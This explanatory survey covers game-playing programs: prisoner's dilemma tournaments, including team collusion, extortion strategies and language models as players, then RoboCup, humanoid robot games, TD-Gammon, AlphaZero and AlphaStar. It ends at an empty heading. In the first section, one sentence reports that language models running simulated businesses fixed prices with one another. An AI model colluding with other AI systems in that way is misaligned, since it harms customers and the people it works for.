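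Such a scheme gives a large advantage. A program with 59 helpers in a field of 223 would gain 2 points a round over mutual cooperation in about a quarter of its games, or about half a point a round overall. In Knight's repetitions of the 1980 tournament, only 0.135 points a round separated the first program from the fifteenth.

The Southampton team won by coordinating its programs, which the rules allowed but the tournament wasn't meant to measure. The sacrifices made sense only because the team cared about its best result and not about how its other 59 programs did. In 2005 the organisers added a league with one entry per person, which removed the easiest way to coordinate. But programs don't need a common author to collude, and language models running simulated businesses have since fixed prices with one another.

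### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found a way for a single program to take the larger share of the gains from cooperation. Most longtime researchers of the game had assumed that no simple strategy could do this against a clever opponent.

Press and Dyson's strategies cooperate with a probability that depends only on what both players did in the previous round. One of their examples cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only it cooperated, 7/26 if only the opponent did, and 0 if both defected. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point a round. Press and Dyson proved that over a long game, this strategy's surplus above that level is three times its opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

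Against an opponent that always cooperates, the program cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73 points a round, while the opponent averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91. The surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of 3 to 1. The opponent cannot average more than 1.91, and if it retaliates, it lowers its own score as well as the program's. Press and Dyson called this extortion. The same mathematics covers Tit for Tat, but with a ratio of 1, so both players average the same score in a long game.

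Extortion does well against an opponent that adapts to raise its own score, but it fails in a population full of extortioners. When two of these programs meet, each one's surplus has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero. They therefore get 1 point each per round, while two Tit for Tats get 3 each. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed in 2013 that this makes extortion strategies unstable in evolving populations. Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found the same year that extortioners could persist in very small populations, but in larger ones mainly helped cooperation get started among defectors and then died out.

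Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin studied the generous counterpart of these strategies. When cooperation breaks down, a generous program ensures that its own score falls further below 3 points a round than its opponent's. It loses many individual games, but in their simulations natural selection favoured it except in very small populations. When Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to Axelrod's field, a generous strategy won and Tit for Tat came fourth.

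### Trained strategies and larger fields

Knight and his colleagues also ran a tournament of 272 strategies, combining Axelrod's entries with a public library of newer ones. Borufsen's program placed 16th, the highest of the 1980 entries. Training algorithms had produced 11 of the top 13 by trying many versions of a strategy and keeping the ones that scored best. The trained strategies cooperate with strong opponents and exploit weak ones, which Axelrod's entrants had tried to do without much success. Their victory is less impressive than it looks because their developers had trained them against strategies from the same library.

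The best human-written strategy was Omega Tit for Tat, which finished third. Wolfgang Slany and Wolfgang Kienreich had entered it in the anniversary tournaments, where Southampton's group tactics overshadowed it. Like Borufsen's program, it mostly plays Tit for Tat but can break out of a deadlock.

That ability matters more if the players sometimes make mistakes. In another test with the original entries, Knight and his colleagues reversed each move with a probability of 1%. When two Tit for Tats meet, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, and they then retaliate against each other until another mistake happens to stop them. Borufsen's program came tenth in this test, ahead of Tit for Tat. Knight and his colleagues point out that the comparison is a little unfair, because the entrants would probably have prepared for mistakes if the rules had mentioned them.

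The tournaments influenced biology and social science far more than programming. Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton used the results to explain how cooperation could evolve among animals. But the winning program was a few lines long, and a faster computer wouldn't have improved it.

### Language models in the tournament

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments that included language models. In six of them, two copies each of an OpenAI model and a Google Gemini model played alongside two copies each of ten well-known strategies, including Tit for Tat. The seventh added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and kept only two of the ten strategies. After each of five phases, strategies with high scores gained copies and strategies with low scores lost them. Before every move, a model received the payoffs,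 the history of the game and the chance that the game would end, and had to write its reasons. The models made 31,949 decisions in all.

The researchers set the chance that a game would end after each round at 10%, 25% or 75%. This changes which behaviour pays. Suppose the opponent plays Tit for Tat and another round follows with probability w. Constant cooperation brings 3/(1 − w) points on average, and constant defection brings 5 + w/(1 − w). A player can also alternate, starting with a defection, which brings 5/(1 − w²). Ignoring the researchers' limit of 30 rounds, the expected points are:

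| Chance of ending | Always cooperate | Alternate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 26.3 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 11.4 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Cooperation with Tit for Tat is the best choice as long as w is at least 2/3. A good player should therefore cooperate with it at 10% and, by a small margin, at 25%, but not at 75%. The models cooperated this often, against all opponents:

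| Tournament | Gemini | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| Older models, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| Newer models, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Newer models, 10%, with a random player added in every phase | 84.4% | 87.3% |
| Newer models, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| Newer models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |
| Newer models with Claude, 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% |

The newer Gemini model behaved roughly as the theory recommends. At 75% it almost always defected, and it grew from two copies to 16 out of 24. The OpenAI model cooperated more than ever and had disappeared by the third phase. Claude cooperated in 95.8% of its moves in the one tournament it played. After an opponent exploited it, it cooperated again in the next round 63% of the time, compared with 47% for OpenAI's model and 9% for Gemini. Each model started that tournament with four copies. Gemini finished with six, Claude with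 five and OpenAI's model with three.

Payne and Alloui-Cros call the models highly competitive. The models rarely died out, but in the first six tournaments they ranked between fourth and ninth of twelve in points per move. With the newer models and a 10% chance of the match ending after each move, the clear winner was a short handwritten program that guesses which of four simple strategies its opponent is using.

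Their finding that populations were most stable at 25% is also weaker than it seems. With two copies of each strategy and rounding to whole numbers, a strategy generally had to score about 12% above average to gain a copy, so small differences in skill did not change the population.

The differences between companies are also uncertain. The researchers ran each tournament only once, with small models that are now out of date. They fixed the randomness setting for the newer OpenAI model and Claude but used the default for Gemini. The gap at 75% is too large to be an accident of single runs or different settings, but it shows only how two particular models behaved, not how a company's models behave in general.

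### Strategy or recall

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is one of the most written-about games, so the models' training data certainly covered it. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were still reasoning. Their opponents included other language models, whose play no textbook describes, and the random endings made every game different. The models also played differently from one another, though they had presumably been trained on much the same literature. The reasons they wrote for their moves covered relevant factors. In a sample of about 3,200 of these, Gemini mentioned how long the game might last about 95% of the time and OpenAI's model about 76%.

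These arguments show less than the researchers claim. Most of the opponents were famous strategies, and the prompt gave the standard payoffs. "Defect if the game is likely to end soon" is a textbook rule, so a model could have followed it at 75% without working anything out. Two models trained on the same books can also learn different habits from them.

The researchers' best evidence that the models' written reasons influenced their moves is that some moves fit mistakes in those reasons. In one game with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini wrote that it expected four rounds. The right number is 1.33, and four would be correct for a 25% chance. Gemini then cooperated, which it almost never did in that tournament. In another game, OpenAI's model wrote that both sides had always cooperated, when its opponent had just defected, and it cooperated as well.

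But a reason that influences a move can still come from memory. In the passage with the wrong number, Gemini also named Tit for Tat, cited its success in earlier tournaments and praised it as "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving", which are Axelrod's terms. The model seems to have combined a remembered strategy with its own incorrect calculation.

A better test would change the payoffs so that the textbook rule gives the wrong answer. If defecting against a cooperator earned 3.5 points instead of 5, cooperating with Tit for Tat would earn 4 points on average and defecting about 3.8, even with a 75% chance of the game ending after each round. This would distinguish a model that works out the values, and so cooperates with Tit for Tat, from one that has only learned to defect in short games.

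## Robot football and humanoid robot games

Robots playing football have to control their bodies and make decisions while the game changes around them, unlike programs that play chess or the prisoner's dilemma. In June 1993 a group of Japanese researchers, including Minoru Asada, Yasuo Kuniyoshi and Hiroaki Kitano, decided to start a football competition for robots. According to the RoboCup Federation's *A Brief History of RoboCup*, they called it the Robot J-League after Japan's new professional league. Within a month so many researchers abroad had asked to join that the group renamed it the Robot World Cup, or RoboCup.

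In *RoboCup*, Kitano, Asada and colleagues proposed football as the successor to chess. Deep Blue had just beaten Kasparov, so AI researchers needed a new standard problem on which to compare methods. Football is harder than chess partly because the ball keeps rolling while the robot thinks. A chess program is given the position of every piece, but a football robot has to work out positions from a camera image that shows only part of the field. Each robot also has to decide for itself and can exchange only a little information with its teammates, whereas a single chess program moves all sixteen pieces.

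RoboCup's founders compared their project to the Apollo programme, which earned little directly but left American industry with valuable technology. They wanted to build a robot team that could beat Brazil's football team, which they thought would take "decades of efforts, if not centuries". RoboCup later set a target of 2050 for a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the World Cup winners under FIFA's official rules.

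The first RoboCup took place in Nagoya in 1997 and drew more than 5,000 spectators. Wheeled robots played in two size classes, and a simulation league let researchers without robots take part. There, a central program calculates how the ball and players move, while a separate program controls each player over a network. A league for Sony's robot dogs followed in 1999. It became the Standard Platform League, in which every team used the same small humanoid, the NAO, so that results depended on software. The Humanoid League began in 2002.

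### Rules that get harder

Scientific American's *Human-Free Kick* (2002) describes a robot called Foot-Prints approaching the ball "step by agonizingly slow step" at the first Humanoid League event and nudging it just past the goalkeeper. The other tests were standing on one leg and a free demonstration before judges. The organisers lowered the scores of the many robots that were on cables or under remote control. They also took 20% off the scores of commercially made robots, to encourage teams to build their own. By 2004 every robot acted autonomously and these deductions were obsolete.

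Gerndt, Seifert and colleagues (2015), in *Humanoid Robots in Soccer*, describe how the rules changed after that. The organisers removed an aid, or added a difficulty, about as soon as the good teams could cope:

| Year | Change | New problem for the robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Two-a-side games for the smallest robots | Playing against moving opponents |
| 2005–2007 | Ban on all-round cameras and laser distance sensors | Seeing only what is in front of them |
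| 2008 | Three players a side | Dividing up the work |
| 2010 | No extra lighting | Recognising colours in ordinary light |
| 2013 | Two yellow goals, no landmark poles | Telling one end from the other |
| 2014 | A field more than twice as large, four players a side | Covering more ground |
| 2015 | Artificial grass and a mostly white ball | Walking on uneven ground, finding the ball without its orange colour |

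The 2013 change made the field symmetrical. A robot on the centre spot now saw the same thing in both directions, so it had to remember where it had started and keep track of every turn. If it lost track after a fall, it could attack its own goal. Team Osaka had won two titles with a camera that saw in all directions, which no human player can do, before the organisers banned such cameras.

The league's statistics are weak evidence of whether robots improved. Gerndt and colleagues found that average goals per game only weakly followed the expected pattern of rising as robots get better and dropping after each harder rule. Goals are a relative measure, like Elo ratings, because better attackers also meet better defenders. The rule changes are better evidence. Robots needed coloured goals and special lighting in 2005 but could play without them ten years later.

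After the 2013 event, RoboCup's trustees complained that the leagues were making small improvements instead of working towards the 2050 goal. The Humanoid League responded by raising the height limit for its smallest class from 60 to 90 centimetres. But the rules don't always get stricter. When the Humanoid and Standard Platform leagues merged in 2026, the organisers did not include reading the referee's visual signals in the main rules, according to the RoboCup Federation's *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026).

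Progress spreads between RoboCup teams because many of them publish their code. *The NUbots Team Description Paper 2015* (2015) describes how an Australian team took the NAO walking software of B-Human, a German team, and adapted it to a different robot for 2012 and 2013. Copying code was harder in the Humanoid League, where teams had different motors, joints and software. Teams have also borrowed methods from other leagues. *B-Human '26* (2026) explains that the team adapted methods from the simulation and small-size leagues to coordinate up to eleven humanoids. This supports the founders' bet that researchers could study team play before they had robots able to play in teams.

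### Did RoboCup advance robotics?

Kiva Systems is the best-known company with roots in RoboCup. Raffaello D'Andrea, who led Cornell University's team to four small-size titles between 1999 and 2003, co-founded the company, and Amazon bought it in 2012 for $775 million. Kiva's wheeled robots carry shelves to warehouse workers. The small-size league poses a similar problem, since a team has to steer several wheeled robots quickly without letting them collide. Nakagawa (2026), in *［ロボカップ世界大会2026］ヒューマノイドとフィジカルAIが変える競技*, calls RoboCup technology one of the origins of Kiva's and says that insiders know this well. She competed in RoboCup's early years and helped run the small-size league before she headed a robotics company. Nobody can say, though, whether D'Andrea would have built much the same robots without RoboCup.

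Gerndt and colleagues, several of whom helped run the Humanoid League, also list technical contributions. One team developed "capture steps" that keep a robot from falling after a collision. Another cooled its motors by evaporating water, and a German-Brazilian team added springs to a common type of motor to absorb shocks. These contributions are useful but modest, and none clearly changed robotics outside the league.

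Much of the best hardware came from outside the league. Honda and Sony had impressive humanoids before the league started, but other research institutes couldn't get them. The winner of the largest size class in 2014 was a modified version of a disaster-response robot that a Korean company had built for a US military competition. Half of the entries in the smallest class that year were based on the same company's DARwIn-OP.

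By 2026 it was normal for teams to buy their robots. The RoboCup Federation made agreements with two Chinese manufacturers, Unitree and Booster Robotics, to supply teams. Yang (2026) reports in *Chinese team successfully defends RoboCup Humanoid title* that 38 teams used Booster's robots and that Chinese-built robots won every gold medal in the humanoid divisions. The ready-made robots also attracted new entrants. Davidson (2026) reports in *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026* that the University of Texas team had three rivals in its humanoid division in 2025 and 21 in 2026.

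Results are easier to interpret when every team uses the same robot. All 16 teams in the 2026 Middle Division used the Booster K1, and B-Human won all eight of its games, averaging 9.2 goals scored and 0.4 conceded per game. Many rivals relied on Booster's own software for movement, while B-Human had trained its robots to run, shoot and stand up. DFKI's *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* (2026) calls this training the decisive advantage. DFKI, a German research centre, isn't neutral, because it runs B-Human jointly with the University of Bremen. But since the hardware was the same, a margin that large must have come mostly from software.

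Nakagawa saw that teams that built their own robots spent so much effort on the hardware that some had little time left for software and strategy. The size classes had an upper limit but no clear lower one, so small, agile robots sometimes had the advantage. Building small robots is a sensible way to win the tournament, but she doubts that it helps develop robots that can play against adults.

The Texas team found at RoboCup that its software was closely fitted to the conditions at home. Its robots had trouble locating themselves and the ball on the larger competition field. At free kicks, they repeatedly tried to pass to a teammate when none was on the field. The team concluded that more testing in simulation would have caught such mistakes.

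### Robots in front of an audience

RoboCup's matches entertain people, but its teams also publish papers and discuss them at a symposium. The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing are more of a show. They grew from 280 teams and about 500 robots at the first games, in August 2025, to 666 teams and 2,056 robots at the second, a year later. The hosts are the Beijing city government, the state-owned China Media Group and two robotics organisations, one of them RoboCup's Asia-Pacific council. Both years had entrants from 16 countries, but *World Humanoid Robot Games return to Beijing with over 2,000 entries* (Shah, 2026) reports that 641 of the 666 teams in 2026 were Chinese.

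Public money also supports some of the contestants. A research centre with local government backing developed Tiangong Ultra, the star of the 2026 games. *The World Humanoid Robot Games are back* (2026), a press release from the Chinese news site China.org.cn, mentions a government fund of 100 billion yuan for robotics and other future industries. Officials want the games to sell robots. One told reporters that robots could "turn medals into orders", and officials invited factories and hotels to watch.

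Spectators often can't tell how much a robot does by itself. In a televised boxing tournament in Hangzhou in May 2025, people used hand-held controllers to choose the punches and kicks of Unitree robots, while the robots' software moved the joints and kept the machines on their feet. Someone who sees a robot recover from a blow may easily think it also chose its next punch.

Remote control was common at the 2025 games too. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute says in the Global Times' *The 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games to start in Beijing in August* that humanoids were until recently little more than remote-controlled toys with an operator running alongside. In the 1,500 metres, a robot collided with an operator and kept running. The robots in the five-a-side football, however, played without human control.

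TRT World's *AI-powered humanoid robots play world's first football match in China* repeats Chinese state media's claim that the match was the first autonomous five-a-side game. That can be true only of larger humanoids, because NAO robots had played five-a-side at RoboCup for years. The rules helped the robots by making opponents wait ten seconds after a free kick.

The organisers tightened the rules in 2026. According to the Global Times, robots had to compete autonomously in every sporting event except "the 100 meters and 400 meters hurdles". The wording leaves unclear whether the exception covers the ordinary 100-metre sprint, the event that got the most attention. In the practical contests, a remote-controlled robot's score counted half as much as an autonomous robot's.

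### What the games measured

Tiangong won the 100 metres in 2025 in 21.50 seconds, according to Euronews' *Видео. В Пекине завершились первые игры роботов-гуманоидов* (2025). In 2026 Tiangong Ultra ran it in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. It also beat the human record for 400 metres by nearly five seconds. The robot's legs and balance had improved greatly in a year, even if an operator steered it in the sprint.

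But these are the best results of one model, and the competitors as a whole were much less reliable. AFP's *Humanoids break records at Beijing Robot Games* (2026) describes robots that failed to start, collapsed after the starting gun or went round the track at a brisk walking pace. Even the new one-minute limit for the 100 metres allowed that pace, since it requires only about six kilometres an hour.

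A sprint time also doesn't measure what happens after the finish. The robots stopped by crashing into a cushion, and helpers carried some away on stretchers, according to Boston 25 News' *2,000 humanoid robots take part in robot olympics* (2026). Others broke or caught fire. A person who can run 100 metres can also slow down, turn round and walk away, so people tend to assume these abilities when they see a running time. For robots, each is a separate engineering problem, and a contest that rewards only speed gives teams little reason to solve them.

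Robot boxing has a similar weakness, because the fights mostly test which robot stays on its feet longer. Kickboxing was new in 2026, and the new rules required robots to fight without operators. One robot lost its balance, folded over the ropes and stayed there until people lifted it away. Aytekin (2026) reports in *Robot ringde nakavt oldu, rakibi zafer dansı yaptı* that another fell after its own attempted blow failed, and that its opponent performed a victory dance.

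Michael Milford, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, told the New York Times that the robots were capable in "very specific and somewhat contrived events" and that most of the sports had little to do with housework. The organisers had partly anticipated this objection by making 21 of the 51 events in 2026 practical tasks, such as assembling parts or cleaning. *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (Yan, 2026) describes one in which a robot picked up a snack with tongs, put it in a microwave and turned the timer. These events are closer to work that people would pay for, but a medal doesn't show how often the robot would drop the snack in a thousand attempts, which a buyer would want to know.

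### How far away 2050 is

On 5 July 2026, B-Human beat HTWK Robots from Leipzig 4–0 at RoboCup in Incheon, South Korea, in the first eleven-a-side match between humanoids. The RoboCup Federation's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls it "a full 11 vs. 11 full-sized soccer game". The match lasted one half. The robots were 95 centimetres tall and played on a field scaled to their size (Electronics For You, 2026). Nakagawa counted only ten robots on one team and nine on the other.

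Even so, it was an advance in coordination, and B-Human's robots passed well and stayed upright in collisions. Ordinary league games are smaller, and most RoboCup matches in 2026 were three-a-side, although the roadmap that Gerndt and colleagues published in 2015 planned six-a-side for 2020. Tsinghua University won the final for the largest robots 6–2. At one point in that match, fouls and other problems removed an entire team from the field, leaving the other free to score.

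Robots have also played against people, but under easier conditions. The wheeled robots that win RoboCup's middle-size league have played friendlies against the organisation's trustees for years. At the Beijing games in 2026, a humanoid played tennis against a person and had to react to shots that nobody had programmed. A football match adds physical contact, which would be unsafe with a robot that sprints faster than Usain Bolt but needs a cushion to stop. Gerndt and colleagues noted that robots over 40 kilograms were a danger to people around them, and they called for softer shells and joints that give way.

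In 2015 Gerndt and colleagues expected each generation of robots to take three to five years, which left only seven to twelve generations before 2050. Manufacturers now seem to be moving faster. Tiangong's sprint time fell by more than half in a year, and many RoboCup teams can now work on team play without first developing a robot body. The next test in the 2015 roadmap is in 2030, when the robots should play a competitive game against eight amateurs and outrun the president of RoboCup.

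## Programs that learn by playing themselves: backgammon, Go and StarCraft

In 1989 a backgammon program called Neurogammon won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad. Gerald Tesauro of IBM, who wrote it, had played 400 games against himself and trained neural networks to prefer the moves he had chosen. Neurogammon was the first learning program to win a tournament, according to *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989).

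A program that imitates a person will usually copy that person's mistakes. Backgammon experts had recently given up several beliefs that almost all of them had held 20 years earlier. For his next program, TD-Gammon, Tesauro used no expert games and let the network play against itself.

### How TD-Gammon learned

A game of backgammon between people lasts 50 or 60 moves, and the players learn the result only at the end. A program that learns from results therefore has to work out which moves deserve the credit. TD-Gammon used temporal-difference learning, in which the network adjusts each estimate of the chance of winning toward the next one. If it gives White a 60% chance, and then 70% after the next move, the first estimate was probably too low.

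Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule for changing the network's weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside it:

change in weights = α × (Y_(t+1) − Y_t) × the sum, for k from 1 to t, of λ^(t−k) × ∇Y_k

Here Y_t is the network's estimate at move t, and α is a small number that limits the size of each correction. The term ∇Y_k lists how much each weight affects the estimate at move k, so the rule changes the most influential weights most. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far back the correction reaches. With λ = 0.7, the latest estimate gets the full correction, the one before it gets 0.7 of it, and the one before that gets 0.49 of it. After the last move, the actual result replaces Y_(t+1), so the corrections ultimately depend on how the game ended.

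The network played both sides, always choosing the move that led to the position it rated highest. At first its weights were random, so it played terribly, and some games went on for thousands of moves. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed enemy pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a network given only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon.

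Tesauro then added the hand-designed features he had built for Neurogammon, which described things that experts look for in a position. The stronger versions that played against leading human players all had these features, so they weren't entirely self-taught:

| Version | Games | Points lost overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | 13 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | 7 |
| 2.1 | 40 | 1 |

These matches were short, and backgammon involves a lot of luck, but experts who studied the program's moves were also impressed. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best players, thought its positional judgment was far better than his own. For 30 years, experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a piece to a valuable but exposed point. TD-Gammon played out the alternatives thousands of times and found that moving one of the rear pieces was better, and tournament players switched to that move.

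Tesauro thought the dice had helped the program learn because they kept producing new positions. In a game without chance, two copies of a program may keep playing the same few lines and learn a bad strategy that happens to work against the other copy. Researchers had already seen this in checkers and Go. A game of backgammon also always ends, even when both players move at random. Other researchers later got a decent backgammon player from self-play with a much cruder learning method, so some of the success that people credited to temporal-difference learning probably came from the game itself.

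### AlphaZero's training loop

Go has no dice, and nobody had written a good evaluation function for it by hand. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from self-play, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi later that year. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop of search, play and training.

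AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability p for each legal move, which estimates how promising the move is. It also outputs a value v, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The program uses these guesses in a Monte Carlo tree search. It runs many simulations, each following a line of moves from the current position. At every step, a simulation favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions in earlier simulations, and that the search hasn't tried often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates that position's value, and the search includes the estimate in the average for every move along the line. More and more simulations follow the good moves. If 600 out of 800 simulations start with the same move, the search gives that move a probability of 75%. The full list of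 these probabilities is called π.

AlphaZero picks moves for both sides from the search probabilities π until the game ends, and the result z is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Random noise in the search makes it try unusual moves, which provides some of the variety that dice provide in backgammon.

The program then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

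The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term penalises differences between the probability the network gave each move and how often the search chose it. If a position has two moves, which the search chose 75% and 25% of the time, and the network predicted 50% for each, this term is 0.69. It falls to its minimum, 0.56, if the network predicts 75% and 25%. The last term keeps the weights small, so that the network is less likely to memorise individual games.

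The loop works because a search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training brings the guess closer to the search's choice, so the next search starts from a better guess and finds still better moves. Training also needs the results of the games, since otherwise the network and the search could produce the same wrong answer.

AlphaGo Zero tested each new version in a match against the previous best, much as Fishtest does for Stockfish, and used the new version to generate games only if it won 55% of the match games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always generated games with its latest weights.

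Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the full account published in *Science* in 2018, report these training times and results:

| Game | Training | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% of games |

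DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, so nine hours of training took as much computing as one chip could do in about five years.

### Two matches against Stockfish

The 2018 chess match was AlphaZero's second against Stockfish. In the first, a year earlier, AlphaZero won 28 games out of 100, drew 72 and lost none. Chess players were astonished, but many doubted that the match was fair.

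Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, explained his objections to the match to Doggers in *AlphaZero Chess*. He said both programs had exactly one minute for each move, although Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into how it decides when to think longer. The version of Stockfish was a year old, ran with more search threads than anyone had properly tested and had far too little memory for storing positions. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. He also called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans", because Stockfish ran on ordinary computers and AlphaZero on chips that nobody outside Google could buy.

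DeepMind answered most of these objections in the second match, which lasted 1,000 games. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and could divide that time as it liked. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship. AlphaZero also won shorter tests against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a library of opening moves.

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% in the first match to 84% in the second. AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to 57.45%, so its lead shrank from about 100 Elo points to about 52. The unusual conditions may therefore explain a good part of its lead in the first match, though 100 games are too few to tell how much. Its lead in the second match, over 1,000 games, is still far too large to be luck.

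AlphaZero and Stockfish can't run on exactly equal hardware, because their designs suit different kinds of chip. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, points out that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, though it lost with a thirtieth. That makes AlphaZero's win hard to explain by hardware alone.

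DeepMind ran both matches itself and never entered AlphaZero in a public tournament. The best independent confirmation came from Leela Chess Zero, which volunteers built on the same principles starting in 2018. Romstad had suggested in 2017 that volunteers might be able to supply the computing power for such a project. Leela beat Stockfish 52.5–47.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2020, shortly before Stockfish adopted a neural network of its own. In chess, self-play clearly sped up progress, including for programs that kept the older kind of search.

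### Why an equal opponent teaches most

A program that plays itself always faces an opponent about as strong as it is, from its first random moves to championship level. This helps because a program can learn little from a game it was almost certain to win or lose.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and p is the program's chance of winning, then the variance of the result, which measures how much results differ from game to game, is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 when the players are equal and about 0.01 when one of them wins 99% of the time. Against a very weak opponent, the program wins almost every game whether it plays well or badly, so the results hardly distinguish its good moves from its bad ones.

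The same quantity determines how much an improvement shows up in the results. In Elo's formula, a small gain in rating raises the expected score in proportion to p(1 − p). A gain of 10 points has this effect:

| Chance of winning | p(1 − p) | Extra wins per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 14 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 11 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 5 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.6 |

At a 99% win rate, results vary less, which makes a small change easier to notice. Even allowing for this, detecting the same improvement takes about 25 times as many games as it would against an equal opponent.

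The argument has limits. Coin tosses have a variance of 0.25 too, but players can't get better at them. AlphaZero also learns from its own searches, so it learns something even from a one-sided game. A copy of the program is equal in strength but has the same blind spots, so it may never play the moves that would expose them.

### StarCraft and the problem of cycles

Suppose a program learns rock, paper, scissors by playing against its latest version. If it starts out preferring rock, training will lead it to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. Each version beats the one before, so the training results look like steady progress even though the program has returned to its original strategy.

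DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) uses this example to explain a problem in StarCraft II, a video game in which each player builds an economy and an army and sees only part of the map. Players choose one of three races: Terran, Protoss or Zerg. Each type of unit is strong against some types and weak against others, so a program that learns to beat its latest opponent can forget how to beat an older one.

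Fictitious self-play, an old remedy for cycling, trains a program against a mixture of all its earlier versions. A program that faces rock, paper and scissors equally often gains nothing by switching from one to another, so training does not push it to cycle through them. The drawback is that the program plays many games against old versions that it almost always beats, and it learns very little from these games.

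AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, therefore met its most difficult opponents more often. If w_B is the agent's chance of beating opponent B, the chance of choosing B for the next game is

(1 − w_B)^k / the sum of (1 − w_C)^k over all opponents C

where a larger k puts more weight on the hardest opponents. Take an agent that beats three old versions 90%, 70% and 40% of the time. With k = 1, it meets them in 10%, 30% and 60% of its games. With k = 2, the shares are about 2%, 20% and 78%. For exploiters that rarely won, DeepMind used w(1 − w) as the weight instead. This is the variance from the previous section, and it favours opponents of similar strength.

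Agents chose their opponents within a league, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe in detail. It had three kinds of agent:

- Three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They played against past members of the league with the weighting above and also against current main agents.
- Three main exploiters played only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
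- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

An exploiter could be useful without being good at StarCraft in general. If it won with one strange early attack, the main agent had to learn to stop that attack. The system regularly reset the exploiters so that they would look for new ways to win. Training took 44 days, with 32 TPUs for each agent, and produced almost 900 players.

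DeepMind tested the parts of the league in shorter training runs. Plain self-play reached an Elo rating of 1519, and an agent that combined it with weighted opponents reached 1540. Despite the similar ratings, the plain self-play agent had forgotten much more. It won an average of 46% of games against the past version it did worst against, compared with about 70% for the combined agent. Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824.

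Human games mattered even more. All the agents started by imitating recorded human games, which alone made them better than 84% of ranked players. During later training, DeepMind penalised them for straying too far from human play. In the short runs, an agent without any human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 418 for the easiest opponent that comes with the game. AlphaZero could begin with random moves because a random chess game still ends in a result that depends on the moves. But a random StarCraft player has about 10^26 possible actions at each step and will almost never carry out the long sequence that a new strategy requires.

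DeepMind then entered AlphaStar on the game's public server, where people play for ratings. Like human players, it saw the map through a movable camera, and DeepMind limited how fast it could act. The final agents were rated 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, which put all three in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8% of ranked players.

AlphaStar still couldn't beat the very best players. It was in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in its region, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, so more than a hundred could have ranked above it. Irpan's *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (2019) reports a rough consensus that the program had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game and won by controlling its units very well.

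AlphaStar also played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents didn't know they were facing a program and couldn't prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar after playing it repeatedly. The league's own exploiters had certainly not found every weakness. In 2023 Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, gave each exploiter a specific goal and reported that these exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses.

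### The amateur trick that beats KataGo

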